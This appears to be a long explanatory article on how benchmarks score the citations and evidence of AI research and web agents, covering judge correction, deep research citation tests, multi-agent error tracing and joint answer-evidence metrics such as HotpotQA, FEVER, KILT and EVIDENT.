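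If people labelled 200 of the agent's claims and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 6 points instead of 11. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using for a fixed number of human labels. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for it to improve on human labels alone, and even then it does so only when the true rate is near the middle of the scale. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. A weaker judge may still save work if its makers can reuse the same human labels for many agents.

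Reusing the labels is risky when the judge's error rates differ between agents. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a shared correction can then rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose 60% of agent A's claims and 63% of agent B's are supported. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.70 for A, whose unsupported claims sound more plausible, and 0.85 for B. If the makers use the average specificity for both, the corrected rates are 64% for A and 59% for B. Measuring the error rates separately for each agent would fix this, but it takes more human labels, and having people label the claims directly may then be cheaper.

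The correction can't help if the judge never detects the problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the judge flagged no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. When the judge flags nothing, the formula gives an estimated defect rate of 0 or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

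## Citations in the reports of deep research agents

A deep research agent reads dozens or hundreds of web pages and writes a long report with citations throughout. A report on housing in Alder might contain a hundred claims and eighty links, and the two-year permit total would be one of those claims.

Nobody can mark the right evidence for such a report in advance. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's agent the same cybersecurity question ten times in April 2026. The median report cited 79 different URLs, but a typical pair of reports had only about two in common. If one report's links served as the reference evidence for another, evidence precision would be under 3%, however good the sources were. (This is one system and one question. Two pages can also contain the same facts, so the reports probably disagreed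 less about the evidence than about the links.)

Labelling the claims afterwards is hard too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested PhD-level specialists by hiding claims with known answers among the ones they had to judge. Without assistance, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

Most scorers test whether each cited page supports its claim, as they would for a short answer. But the pages are not in a fixed collection, so the scorer has to download each one again, and by then it may have moved, changed or gone behind a paywall.

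### Counting the citations that hold up

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, set agents 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Their citation scores take four steps:

1. A judge extracts each statement from the report along with the URL it cites.
2. If several statements cite the same URL for the same fact, the judge keeps only one.
3. A program downloads the text of the page.
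4. The judge decides whether the page supports the statement.

Write $N_{u,t}$ for the number of statement–URL pairs in the report on task $t$, $N_{s,t}$ for the number that the judge accepts, and $T$ for the set of tasks. The two scores are:

$$\text{Citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}}, \qquad \text{Effective citations} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} N_{s,t}$$

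Citation accuracy is a kind of citation precision, and a report that cites nothing scores 0. It ignores claims without citations, so a report with five well-cited claims and a hundred uncited ones would get 100%. The count of effective citations would be low for that report, but it also tends to rise with length. The last column below is a rough estimate from the other two.

| Agent, spring 2025 | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report | Unsupported citations per report |
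|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | about 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 | about 2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | about 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | about 12 |

Gemini gave by far the most good citations and also the most bad ones. Which agent is better depends on whether the reader plans to check the citations.

The judge looks at one URL at a time, so if the report cited a separate page for each year in Alder's total of 650 permits, both citations would count as unsupported. The judge also removes duplicates only within a URL, so an agent that cites five URLs for one fact can earn five effective citations.

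The judge's errors probably matter less here. On 100 pairs, it accepted 96% of those that people accepted and rejected 92% of those that people rejected. Correcting for those rates would raise each agent's accuracy by at most about 3 points.

These results are too old to describe current products. The maintainers also switched the judge for citation scores from Gemini-2.5-Flash to GPT-5.4-mini in May 2026, according to Ayanami0730's *DeepResearch Bench* page on GitHub. Their announcement gives no comparison between the new citation judge and human experts, although they did make that comparison for candidates for a separate judge, which grades overall report quality. A difference between an agent's citation accuracy scores before and after the switch could therefore come from the change of judge.

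Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built DeepResearchEval, which searches the web for evidence about a report's statements, including those without citations. This tests whether the statements are true, but not whether the report gave readers a way to check them.

### Comparing every statement with every source

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, compare each statement in a report with every source that the report lists, including the ones the statement doesn't cite. The results go into two grids. In the first, $C_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$. In the second, $S_{ij}$ is 1 if source $j$ supports statement $i$. Then:

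$$\text{Citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum C_{ij}}, \qquad \text{Citation thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum S_{ij}}$$

Here are both grids together for a short report on Alder:

| Statement | 2018 permit report | Five-year table | News article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder issued 310 permits in 2018 | cited, supports | cited, supports | – |
| It issued 340 permits in 2019 | – | supports, but not cited | cited, no support |
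| Most of them were for new homes | – | – | cited, no support |

Two of the four citations are accurate, so citation accuracy is 1/2. The report uses two of the three available supporting links, so citation thoroughness is 2/3. The share of relevant statements that no listed source supports is 1/3.

The extra comparisons distinguish the second statement from the third. A test of the cited pages alone would reject both. The grids show that the second needs only a different link, while the third needs new evidence or must be removed.

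Like recall over reference evidence, thoroughness is low when several sources state the same fact and the report cites only one of them.

Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine search engines and research agents in August 2025. More than half were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. These are the results for the research agents:

| Agent | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Statements with no support |
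|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

Some of these figures look doubtful. Gemini's accuracy is 50.3% in the published table but 40.3% in the accompanying text. The table also implies that Gemini's reports contained about five citations each but cited 28 of their 33 sources. For GPT-5, three measures are exactly 87.5% and a fourth is 12.5%, which would be a strange coincidence for averages over 303 questions.

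The judge and the unreadable pages add more uncertainty. Across 100 checks, the judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's verdicts. About 15% of the URLs led to pages that the program couldn't read, and Venkit and colleagues left those sources out. A statement whose only support was behind a paywall presumably counted as unsupported.

Perplexity's agent came first of four on citation accuracy in *DeepResearch Bench* and fourth of five here. The agents may have changed between April and August, and the questions and judges were different. At least one of these differences has a large effect, so a product's citation accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

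### Working links and unsupported claims

A citation can fail in several ways, which a single accuracy score lumps together. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) check separately whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the claim. The researchers, from the consultancy PwC, tested 14 models as deep research agents with web search. The questions came from *DeepResearch Bench* and BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions.

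A program extracts the citations without using a language model. It removes blocks of code, converts the report's formatting into a tree, and picks out the citations, such as numbered references, footnotes and inline links. It also expands ranges, so a reference to sources 1–3 becomes three citations. Then it splits the text into sentences and attaches the citations to them. Unlike a judge, the program extracts the same pairs of sentences and citations every time.

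Each sentence–URL pair then goes through three checks, and each check gives a score of 0 or 1:

- **Link Works**: the page loads and returns content. Dead links, paywalls and timeouts fail.
- **Relevant Content**: a judge decides whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence.
- **Fact Check**: a judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The pair fails if the page contradicts them or doesn't contain them, or if the judge is unsure.

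In the results, "success" is the share of queries for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Success | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
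| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
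| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 closed models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but Fact Check scores ranged from 39% to 77%. Someone who clicks a few links and skims the pages would probably trust the report too much. The three open models often failed to produce a cited report. Models released since then may score differently.

The gap between relevance and support seems too large to be only an artefact, but several features of the method probably exaggerate it.

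The rule for attaching citations also affects the score. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every preceding uncited sentence. For example, a paragraph might say in three sentences that Alder's library opened in 2016, cost $4 million and is popular with students, with one citation at the end. If the cited page supports only the sentence about students, the paragraph gets one pass and two failures. If the citation applied only to its own sentence, the paragraph would get one pass and no failures. The program also can't recognise a sentence that needs no source, so it may send an opening remark to the Fact Check. Models that cite once per paragraph will tend to lose more points under this rule than models that cite every sentence.

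As in *DeepResearch Bench*, the judge also sees only one page at a time, so a claim that needs two pages can fail twice.

The length of the source text may matter even more. For the relevance check, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. That is usually enough to identify the topic, but a specific number may appear much later. Onweller and colleagues don't mention a cut for the Fact Check, though their published algorithm passes the same stored page text to both checks. If the cut applied to both, many supported claims would have failed because the evidence came after the first 5,000 characters. This would produce the pattern of high relevance with low factual support. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report a rate of agreement.

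The sample also seems smaller than stated. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 queries, but a success rate of 83.3% would then mean 108.3 successful reports, and rates of 16.7%, 93.3% and 96.7% are impossible too. All 14 rates are multiples of 1/30, so each model probably answered 30 queries. Pixtral Large's scores would then be based on five reports. The difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini is probably too large to be due to chance, but the models between 45% and 59% could easily change order with another 30 queries.

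Onweller and colleagues also conclude that providers whose models cite more have lower factual accuracy, but the evidence for this is thin. They give the total number of cited sentences only for GPT-5 Mini (1,272), and they place Google in the middle, although its two models have a lower average Fact Check score than OpenAI's four.

### More searching, less support

To test the effect of search more directly, Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls and repeated the three checks. At every limit, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant. The Fact Check scores fell:

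| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of about 42%, should be in percentage points, because it is the mean of a 61.9-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22.1-point drop for Claude Opus 4.6. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4's score fell by 79% and Claude Opus 4.6's by 28%.

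The paper doesn't give the number of citations at each limit, but the percentages suggest it was small. At 50 calls, Claude's scores on the three checks were 98.0%, 98.0% and 61.2%, which match 48, 48 and 30 out of 49 citations. Every other row also fits a total below 150. Larger totals could produce the same percentages, but small ones would be unlikely to fit so well by chance. At two calls, the smallest totals that fit are 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude.

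If those totals are right, Claude's starting score of 80% is based on only five citations, and its decline could be chance. GPT-5.4's decline, from 45 of 98 citations at 10 calls to 20 of 120 at 150 calls, would be harder to attribute to chance. But the 120 citations may come from only one or two reports, in which case a single bad report could account for most of the drop.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model that has retrieved more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations. After two searches, a model can do little more than restate one or two pages, and restatements are easy to support. After 150 searches, it can compare and combine sources, and the resulting sentences will tend to fail a check against one page at a time. It may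 also cite details from late in long documents, which would fail if the Fact Check used only the first 5,000 characters.

A falling share of supported citations doesn't necessarily mean less supported information either. If the citation totals are the smallest that fit the reported shares, GPT-5.4 had 11 supported citations with 2 calls, 54 with 50 calls and 20 with 150. Reporting the number of supported citations next to the share, as *DeepResearch Bench* does, would show whether the extra searching was worth it.

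### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Many deep research systems use several agents. In AI-Q, for example, searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and a main agent, the orchestrator, writes the report. A claim can lose its citation or change its meaning at any handover, and a score for the finished report doesn't show where the error occurred.

Hirsch and colleagues test one agent at a time by comparing each sentence it wrote with the material it received. Their test takes five steps and stops at the first failure:

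1. A judge extracts every passage from the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the sentence is a *hallucination*.
2. The judge works out which citations belong to each of those passages.
3. The judge sets aside the passages with no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the mistake is *uncited input reliance*.
4. The judge works out which citations belong to the sentence itself. If there are none, the mistake is *uncited output*.
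5. The judge keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If those don't support it, the mistake is *insufficient citations*.

For example, the orchestrator might receive three notes. One gives 310 permits for 2018 and cites report A, another gives 340 for 2019 and cites report B, and the third is an uncited claim that builders expect demand to grow.

| What the orchestrator writes | Its citations | Verdict |
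|---|---|---|
| Alder issued 650 permits in two years, a county record | A and B | hallucination |
| Builders expect demand to grow | A | uncited input reliance |
| Alder issued 650 permits in two years | none | uncited output |
| Alder issued 650 permits in two years | A | insufficient citations |
| Alder issued 650 permits in two years | A and B | no mistake |

The repair depends on the verdict. In the third and fourth rows, the orchestrator had the right citations in its notes and only needed to copy them. One real case of uncited output concerned Berkshire Hathaway's plan to keep most of its major holdings regardless of price. The researcher's note cited the company's 1992 shareholder letter, but the orchestrator dropped the link.

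"Hallucination" here means that the claim was not in the agent's input, so the claim may still be true. In one case, the orchestrator added details about a Japanese study of food safety that were not in any of its notes, though some were in the study it cited. A check of the cited page could have accepted those details, but the local test rejects them because they were not in the notes.

The last step can be too strict. If a note cites two sources that each support a claim and the orchestrator keeps only one, the test discards the note and can mark the citations as insufficient even though the remaining source is enough.

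Hirsch and colleagues look for where a mistake in the final report began. They start with sentences whose citations don't support them and run the test on the orchestrator. If the orchestrator passes, they follow the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and test that agent, and so on until they find a failure or reach a web page. They check each citation against the copy of the page in the system's log, so later changes to the page don't affect the result.

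They applied this to 20 *DeepResearch Bench* tasks and the three open-source systems that ranked highest on its leaderboard in May 2026.

| System | Citation recall | Orchestrator's share of the report's mistakes | Orchestrator's own mistake rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100.0% | 92.5% |

In AI-Q, 200 of the 236 mistakes came from the orchestrator. About 30% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were problems with citations. AI-Q's researchers made mistakes in 70.8% of their sampled sentences, more than twice the orchestrator's rate, but accounted for only 14.8% of the mistakes in the report.

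Part of the explanation is that many of the researchers' sentences never reach the report. The method also favours the researchers, because it traces each mistake backwards from the end and stops at the first failure. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then repeats it without a citation, the method blames only the orchestrator. So the orchestrator did something wrong in 84.7% of the mistakes, but a perfect orchestrator wouldn't necessarily prevent all of them, since it would still copy some invented figures.

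The kind of mistake differed between systems. MS-Agent's orchestrator almost never hallucinated, but its reports sometimes cited the system's notes by their internal numbers, and a reader can't open those notes. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the mistakes were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. This may be because TrajectoryKit runs a much smaller model than the other two orchestrators. Its reports were still competitive with MS-Agent's on *DeepResearch Bench*'s measure of report quality, so reports can score high on quality with a citation recall of 7.1%.

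Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q, one at a time, on 50 tasks. The first gave the orchestrator extracts from the web pages instead of the researchers' notes, because extracts were the most reliable material in the system. The second added one instruction to the orchestrator's prompt, telling it not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
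|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Each change raised citation recall by about 5 points with hardly any effect on report quality. The figures after ± are standard errors, and a 5-point gain is not much larger than one of them, so the result is encouraging but could be due to chance. Comparing the versions task by task could make the result more certain, since all three answered the same questions. The original system's recall was 58.7% on the first 20 tasks and 64.5% on all 50, so the choice of tasks alone shifted recall by more than either change did. Nobody has reported results for both changes together.

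### Probes for completeness and sufficiency

Even a correct citation can mislead if the report leaves out an important qualification or builds too much on a weak source. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* (2026) describes three automated checks, which the agency calls probes. A judge applies each one to every citation in a report, using a strict written rubric:

- **Faithfulness**: does the source support the claim?
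- **Completeness**: does the report convey the source's full message, or only a convenient part of it?
- **Sufficiency**: is the source strong enough for the claim?

Faithfulness is the familiar test of whether a source supports a claim. Completeness and sufficiency catch other problems. Suppose Alder's 2019 report lists 340 permits and says in the next sentence that builders later gave up 90 of them. An agent that cites the page for "Alder issued 340 permits" passes on faithfulness but may fail on completeness, especially if it is writing about how many homes the town will gain. If the agent writes that new building has lowered rents and cites a resident's letter to the local paper, the citation fails on sufficiency, because the letter makes that claim but one resident's opinion can't establish it.

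NIST tests the probes on its own open-source research agent, which works from a curated collection of documents, so the pages don't vanish between the report and the check. But this agent never has to decide which websites to trust, which is a large part of research on the open web. The probes give a reason for each verdict and record both in a log that a person or another program can read. They can also run while the agent is working, so it can fix a bad citation.

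NIST's May 2026 description gives no results, so it's unclear how often the probes match human judgment. This matters most for completeness and sufficiency, because how much context a claim needs and how strong its source must be depend on how the reader wants to use the claim.

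## Scores that require both a right answer and right evidence

Suppose a benchmark reports that 82% of an agent's answers are right and that 79% of its answers come with the right evidence. Someone who wants grounded answers needs to know how often an answer is both right and backed by the right evidence, which can't be worked out from these two averages.

### What two averages leave open

An agent that answers 100 questions might get 18 wrong and cite the wrong evidence for 21. If no question has both problems, 39 questions have one, leaving 61 with a right answer and right evidence. If every wrong answer also has wrong evidence, only 21 questions have a problem, leaving 79. The share of questions with both a right answer and right evidence can therefore be anywhere from 61% to 79%.

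In general, let $a$ be the share of right answers, $e$ the share with right evidence and $j$ the share with both. The share with at least one of the two is $a + e - j$, which can't exceed 1, and $j$ can't exceed either $a$ or $e$. So:

$$\max(0,\ a+e-1) \ \le\ j \ \le\ \min(a, e)$$

Multiplying the averages gives 0.82 × 0.79, or about 65%, which equals the joint share only if right answers and right evidence are independent. The same bounds hold for graded scores between 0 and 1 if $j$ is the average of the answer score $a_i$ times the evidence score $e_i$. For each question, $(1-a_i)(1-e_i) \ge 0$, so $a_i e_i \ge a_i + e_i - 1$.

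Some benchmarks include all three numbers. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced about 113,000 questions that mostly need facts from two Wikipedia articles, with the supporting sentences marked. An answer or a set of sentences is an exact match if it is identical to the reference. The first row below is the paper's own baseline, and the second is QFE, a later system whose results appear in *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019).

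| System | Answer exact match | Evidence exact match | Range the bounds allow | If unrelated | Actual joint share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45.5% | 22.2% | 0% to 22.2% | 10.1% | 12.0% |
| QFE | 53.7% | 58.8% | 12.5% to 53.7% | 31.6% | 35.4% |

In both cases, right answers and right evidence occur together slightly more often than they would by chance. The baseline cited exactly the right evidence for about 26% of its right answers and 19% of its wrong ones.

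Systems with similar answer scores can have very different joint scores. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) compares several systems on HotpotQA. Two of them had answer exact-match scores of 49.5% and 49.7%, but their joint exact-match scores were 22.3% and 14.6%.

Multiplying the share of questions with complete evidence by the accuracy on those questions gives the share with both a right answer and complete evidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, tested a memory system called NEMORI on questions about long conversations. It retrieved all the marked evidence for 68.8% of the questions and answered about 93% of those correctly, so roughly 64% of all questions had both. Its overall accuracy was 80.7%, so roughly 17% had a right answer without complete evidence.

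### Rules from HotpotQA, FEVER and KILT

A benchmark has an answer score and an evidence score for each question, so it can combine the two before averaging across questions. It can require both scores to pass a threshold, multiply them, or use the evidence score only when the answer is right.

HotpotQA's joint exact match is the strictest threshold rule. One HotpotQA question asks for the former band of a musician who died just before his group released an album. Annotators marked five of the eight sentences in two paragraphs as evidence, and a system that picks four of the five, or all five and one more, scores zero even if its answer is right. People often fail this test too. When Yang and colleagues compared the original annotators' answers and evidence with those of other people, the joint exact match was only 52.3%.

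They therefore also report a joint F1, which multiplies precision with precision and recall with recall:

$$P = P_{\text{ans}} P_{\text{ev}}, \qquad R = R_{\text{ans}} R_{\text{ev}}, \qquad \text{Joint } F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Answer precision and recall count the words that an answer shares with the reference answer. People's joint F1 was 82.6.

*Compiled Memory* (2026), which describes a method for refining an agent's instructions, instead defines joint F1 as answer F1 times evidence F1. Its results aren't comparable with results under HotpotQA's definition, because the two formulas can give different scores for the same output. Suppose an answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and its evidence has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. HotpotQA's formula gives 0.50, and the product of the F1 scores is 0.44. If the evidence also has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, HotpotQA's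 formula gives 0.40, and the product is still 0.44.

*Compiled Memory* also gives a good reason to use a joint score. An early version of its method learned only from how the agent reached its answers. Answer F1 rose but evidence F1 fell, which would have looked like progress under an answer-only score.

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, built a set of 185,445 claims for systems to check against Wikipedia. A system labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Their best system chose the right label for 50.9% of claims, but for only 31.9% when it also had to supply the right evidence. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) made the stricter figure the main measure and called it the FEVER score. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later benchmark that adds evidence from tables, writes the rule like this:

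$$\text{Score} = 1 \iff \hat{y} = y \ \text{ and } \ E \subseteq \hat{E} \text{ for some } E \in \mathbb{E}$$

Here $y$ is the right label, $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{E}$ are the system's label and evidence, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the collection of reference sets. A system gets credit only if its evidence includes at least one complete reference set. Extra sentences do not lower the score, but *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018) gives a limit of five sentences per claim, which stops a system from submitting everything it finds.

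A joint score can still be easy to game if some questions need no evidence. The shared task had equal numbers of claims with each label, and claims labeled as lacking enough information required no evidence. A system that gave every claim that label would score 33.3%, slightly more than the best result in the original paper.

Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *KILT*, extended the idea to answers that can earn partial credit. KILT combines 11 datasets that all use the same copy of Wikipedia. A system returns a ranked list of pages with each answer. If a reference set has $R$ pages, R-precision is the share of the system's top $R$ pages that belong to the set, and the best-fitting set counts. With $s$ for the answer's usual score:

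$$\text{KILT score} = s \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{R-precision} = 1]$$

The answer can still earn partial credit, but the evidence either passes or fails. To compare all these rules, suppose an agent answers the earlier question about Alder's road budget five times. The reference pages are 12 and 47.

| Answer | Pages cited, in order | Joint exact match | FEVER's rule | KILT's rule | Joint F1 | Evidence F1, right answers only |
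|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 12, 47 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right | 12, 13, 47, 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Right | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Right | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong | 12, 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | – |
| **Average** | | **0.20** | **0.40** | **0.20** | **0.47** | **0.58** |

The same five answers score from 0.20 to 0.58. The second answer fails exact match because it cites extra pages, and it fails KILT's rule because it lists page 13 before page 47. It would pass KILT's rule if the agent had listed the same four pages in a better order. Scoring by order makes sense for a search engine's results but is arbitrary for citations.

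Like plain evidence F1, joint F1 gives the second and third answers the same score, but FEVER's rule correctly scores the second higher. A threshold on complete evidence is usually closer to what a reader needs, while a product is better at showing small improvements in a weak system. CiteVQA's Strict Attributed Accuracy is a threshold rule, and EG-VQA's Grounded Answer Score is a product.

The last column leaves out the wrong answer instead of counting it as zero. It measures evidence quality only for right answers, so an agent could score 1.00 by answering one question correctly with fully supporting evidence and getting all the others wrong.

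The choice of rule can also change which system looks best. These are KILT's results on its version of FEVER, for three systems that search Wikipedia before they label a claim:

| System | Right label | Right label and right pages |
|---|---|---|
| BART + DPR | 86.7% | 47.7% |
| RAG | 86.3% | 53.5% |
| BERT + DPR | 69.7% | 58.6% |

Requiring evidence reverses the ranking. Petroni and colleagues describe the combined scores as consistent with the plain ones, which is broadly true of their other datasets but not of this one. Scores drop most when a question needs two pages. RAG answered 27.0% of HotpotQA questions exactly, but only 3.2% when both pages also had to be at the top of its list.

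### EVIDENT

*EVIDENT* applies a threshold rule to agents that operate live websites. Its 220 tasks, 70 in English and 150 in Korean, cover 31 kinds of site. In 77 tasks, the agent has to match everyday wording to a site's own labels, such as "storm warning board" to weather alerts. In 71, it has to infer what the user needs from their situation, and in 72 it has to use something visual, such as a badge or a photo.

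For each task in EVIDENT, people wrote a short list of evidence checks instead of a conventional answer key, because live sites change and many tasks have several good answers. In one task, a user with a tiny apartment and a cousin who sometimes stays over asks for something suitable from IKEA. To pass the checks, the agent must have identified a compact kind of furniture for guests, confirmed on the page that someone can sleep on it without it dominating the room, and considered visible details such as its price or dimensions. Any product that meets these checks is acceptable.

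Under the guidelines, annotators had to include a fact in a task's checks if the answer would be a lucky guess without it. To test whether the checks depend on who writes them, two annotators independently wrote new ones for 50 tasks, and a third found the two sets equivalent for 48. The third annotator also found that the original checks followed the guidelines for 49 of the 50 tasks. The agreement is strong, but all three people worked from the same guidelines, so it doesn't show that the guidelines require the right amount of evidence.

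A judge model then makes three yes/no decisions about each run. Let $s$ be 1 if the answer completes the task, $e$ be 1 if the agent saw everything that the checks require, and $g$ be 1 if what it saw supports every core claim in its answer. Over $N$ tasks, the scores are:

$$\text{Task success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum s, \qquad \text{Evidence success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum s\,e, \qquad \text{Grounded success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum s\,e\,g$$

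Each rate counts a subset of the runs counted by the previous rate, so the difference between two rates is a share of tasks. This avoids the problem with separate averages.

Here are the results for the three commercial agents, with both languages combined. The Claude and GPT rows are calculated from the published rates for each language.

| Agent | Task success | Grounded success | Completed without the required evidence | Completed with claims beyond the evidence |
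|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.2% | 48.6% | 12.7% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.9% | 31.8% | 29.1% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.9% | 35.0% | 11.4% | 14.5% |

Claude completed 33 more tasks than GPT-5.4 but had 7 fewer grounded successes. The last two columns also suggest different remedies. Claude most often failed to look at something it needed to see, while Gemini more often saw the required evidence and then claimed too much. (The tests took place in May 2026, and all three companies have released newer models since.)

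In one run without the required evidence, a user with a finance background and no technical training asks for a beginner's data analytics certificate on Coursera. The agent waits on the home page without clicking anything, then recommends Google's certificate and describes its curriculum in detail. A card on the home page shows the certificate's name and provider, but nothing on the screen indicates that it suits beginners, which is the user's main requirement. In another run, an agent views the required evidence, photos of a recreation area, but then says they show a child playing in the sand. The human annotators found that the photos didn't support this.

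Grounded success doesn't seem to come from browsing longer. On the Korean tasks, Gemini's grounded runs averaged 15.9 steps, compared with 18.9 for all the tasks it completed.

EVIDENT checks what the agent saw and doesn't require it to cite anything. A grounded success means the evidence was on the agent's screen at some point, but the user may have no easy way to find it.

### Which answers the rate counts

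A benchmark can report the same unsupported answers as a share of all questions or as a share of the right answers. *DataTrace*, the benchmark on tracing data faults, reports both. A program records every object the agents inspect. In one example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because an exchange rate is a day old. The reference evidence is the chain of three tables that carries the old rate into the revenue figure. An agent can name the right table by tracing this chain, but it can also do so by reading only the dashboard and a log.

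DataTrace calls a right answer a lucky guess if the agent inspected less than half of the reference evidence. Grounded accuracy is the share of all cases with a right answer that isn't a lucky guess. These are three of its results, each from 128 cases:

| Agent | Right answers | Grounded accuracy | Lucky guesses, of all cases | Lucky guesses, of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% | 10.2% | 14.8% |
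| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% | 7.0% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 3.1% | 16.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the most lucky guesses of the three as a share of all cases, but only because it has by far the most right answers. It has the fewest as a share of right answers, which is the better measure for deciding how far to trust an answer that is known to be right. That measure is unreliable for weak agents because they have so few right answers. The 60% rate for Qwen3-30B, a small model, comes from three lucky guesses among five right answers.

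The halfway threshold is lenient. An agent that inspected two of the three tables in the exchange-rate example would pass, even if it never opened the faulty one. An agent that opened every object in the system would also pass, which is why DataTrace reports evidence precision as well.

*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores with different denominators in the same results table. The benchmark has 61,210 questions about what an agent should remember from earlier sessions with a user. The model builds its own store of memories, retrieves some of them and answers. Grounded accuracy is the share of all questions for which the answer is right and the retrieved memories support it. The ungrounded-correct rate is the share of right answers that the retrieved memories don't support.

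| Model | Right answers | Grounded accuracy | Ungrounded-correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 74.9% | 69.3% | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.6% | 46.4% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.4% | 40.7% | 4.0% | 42.1% |
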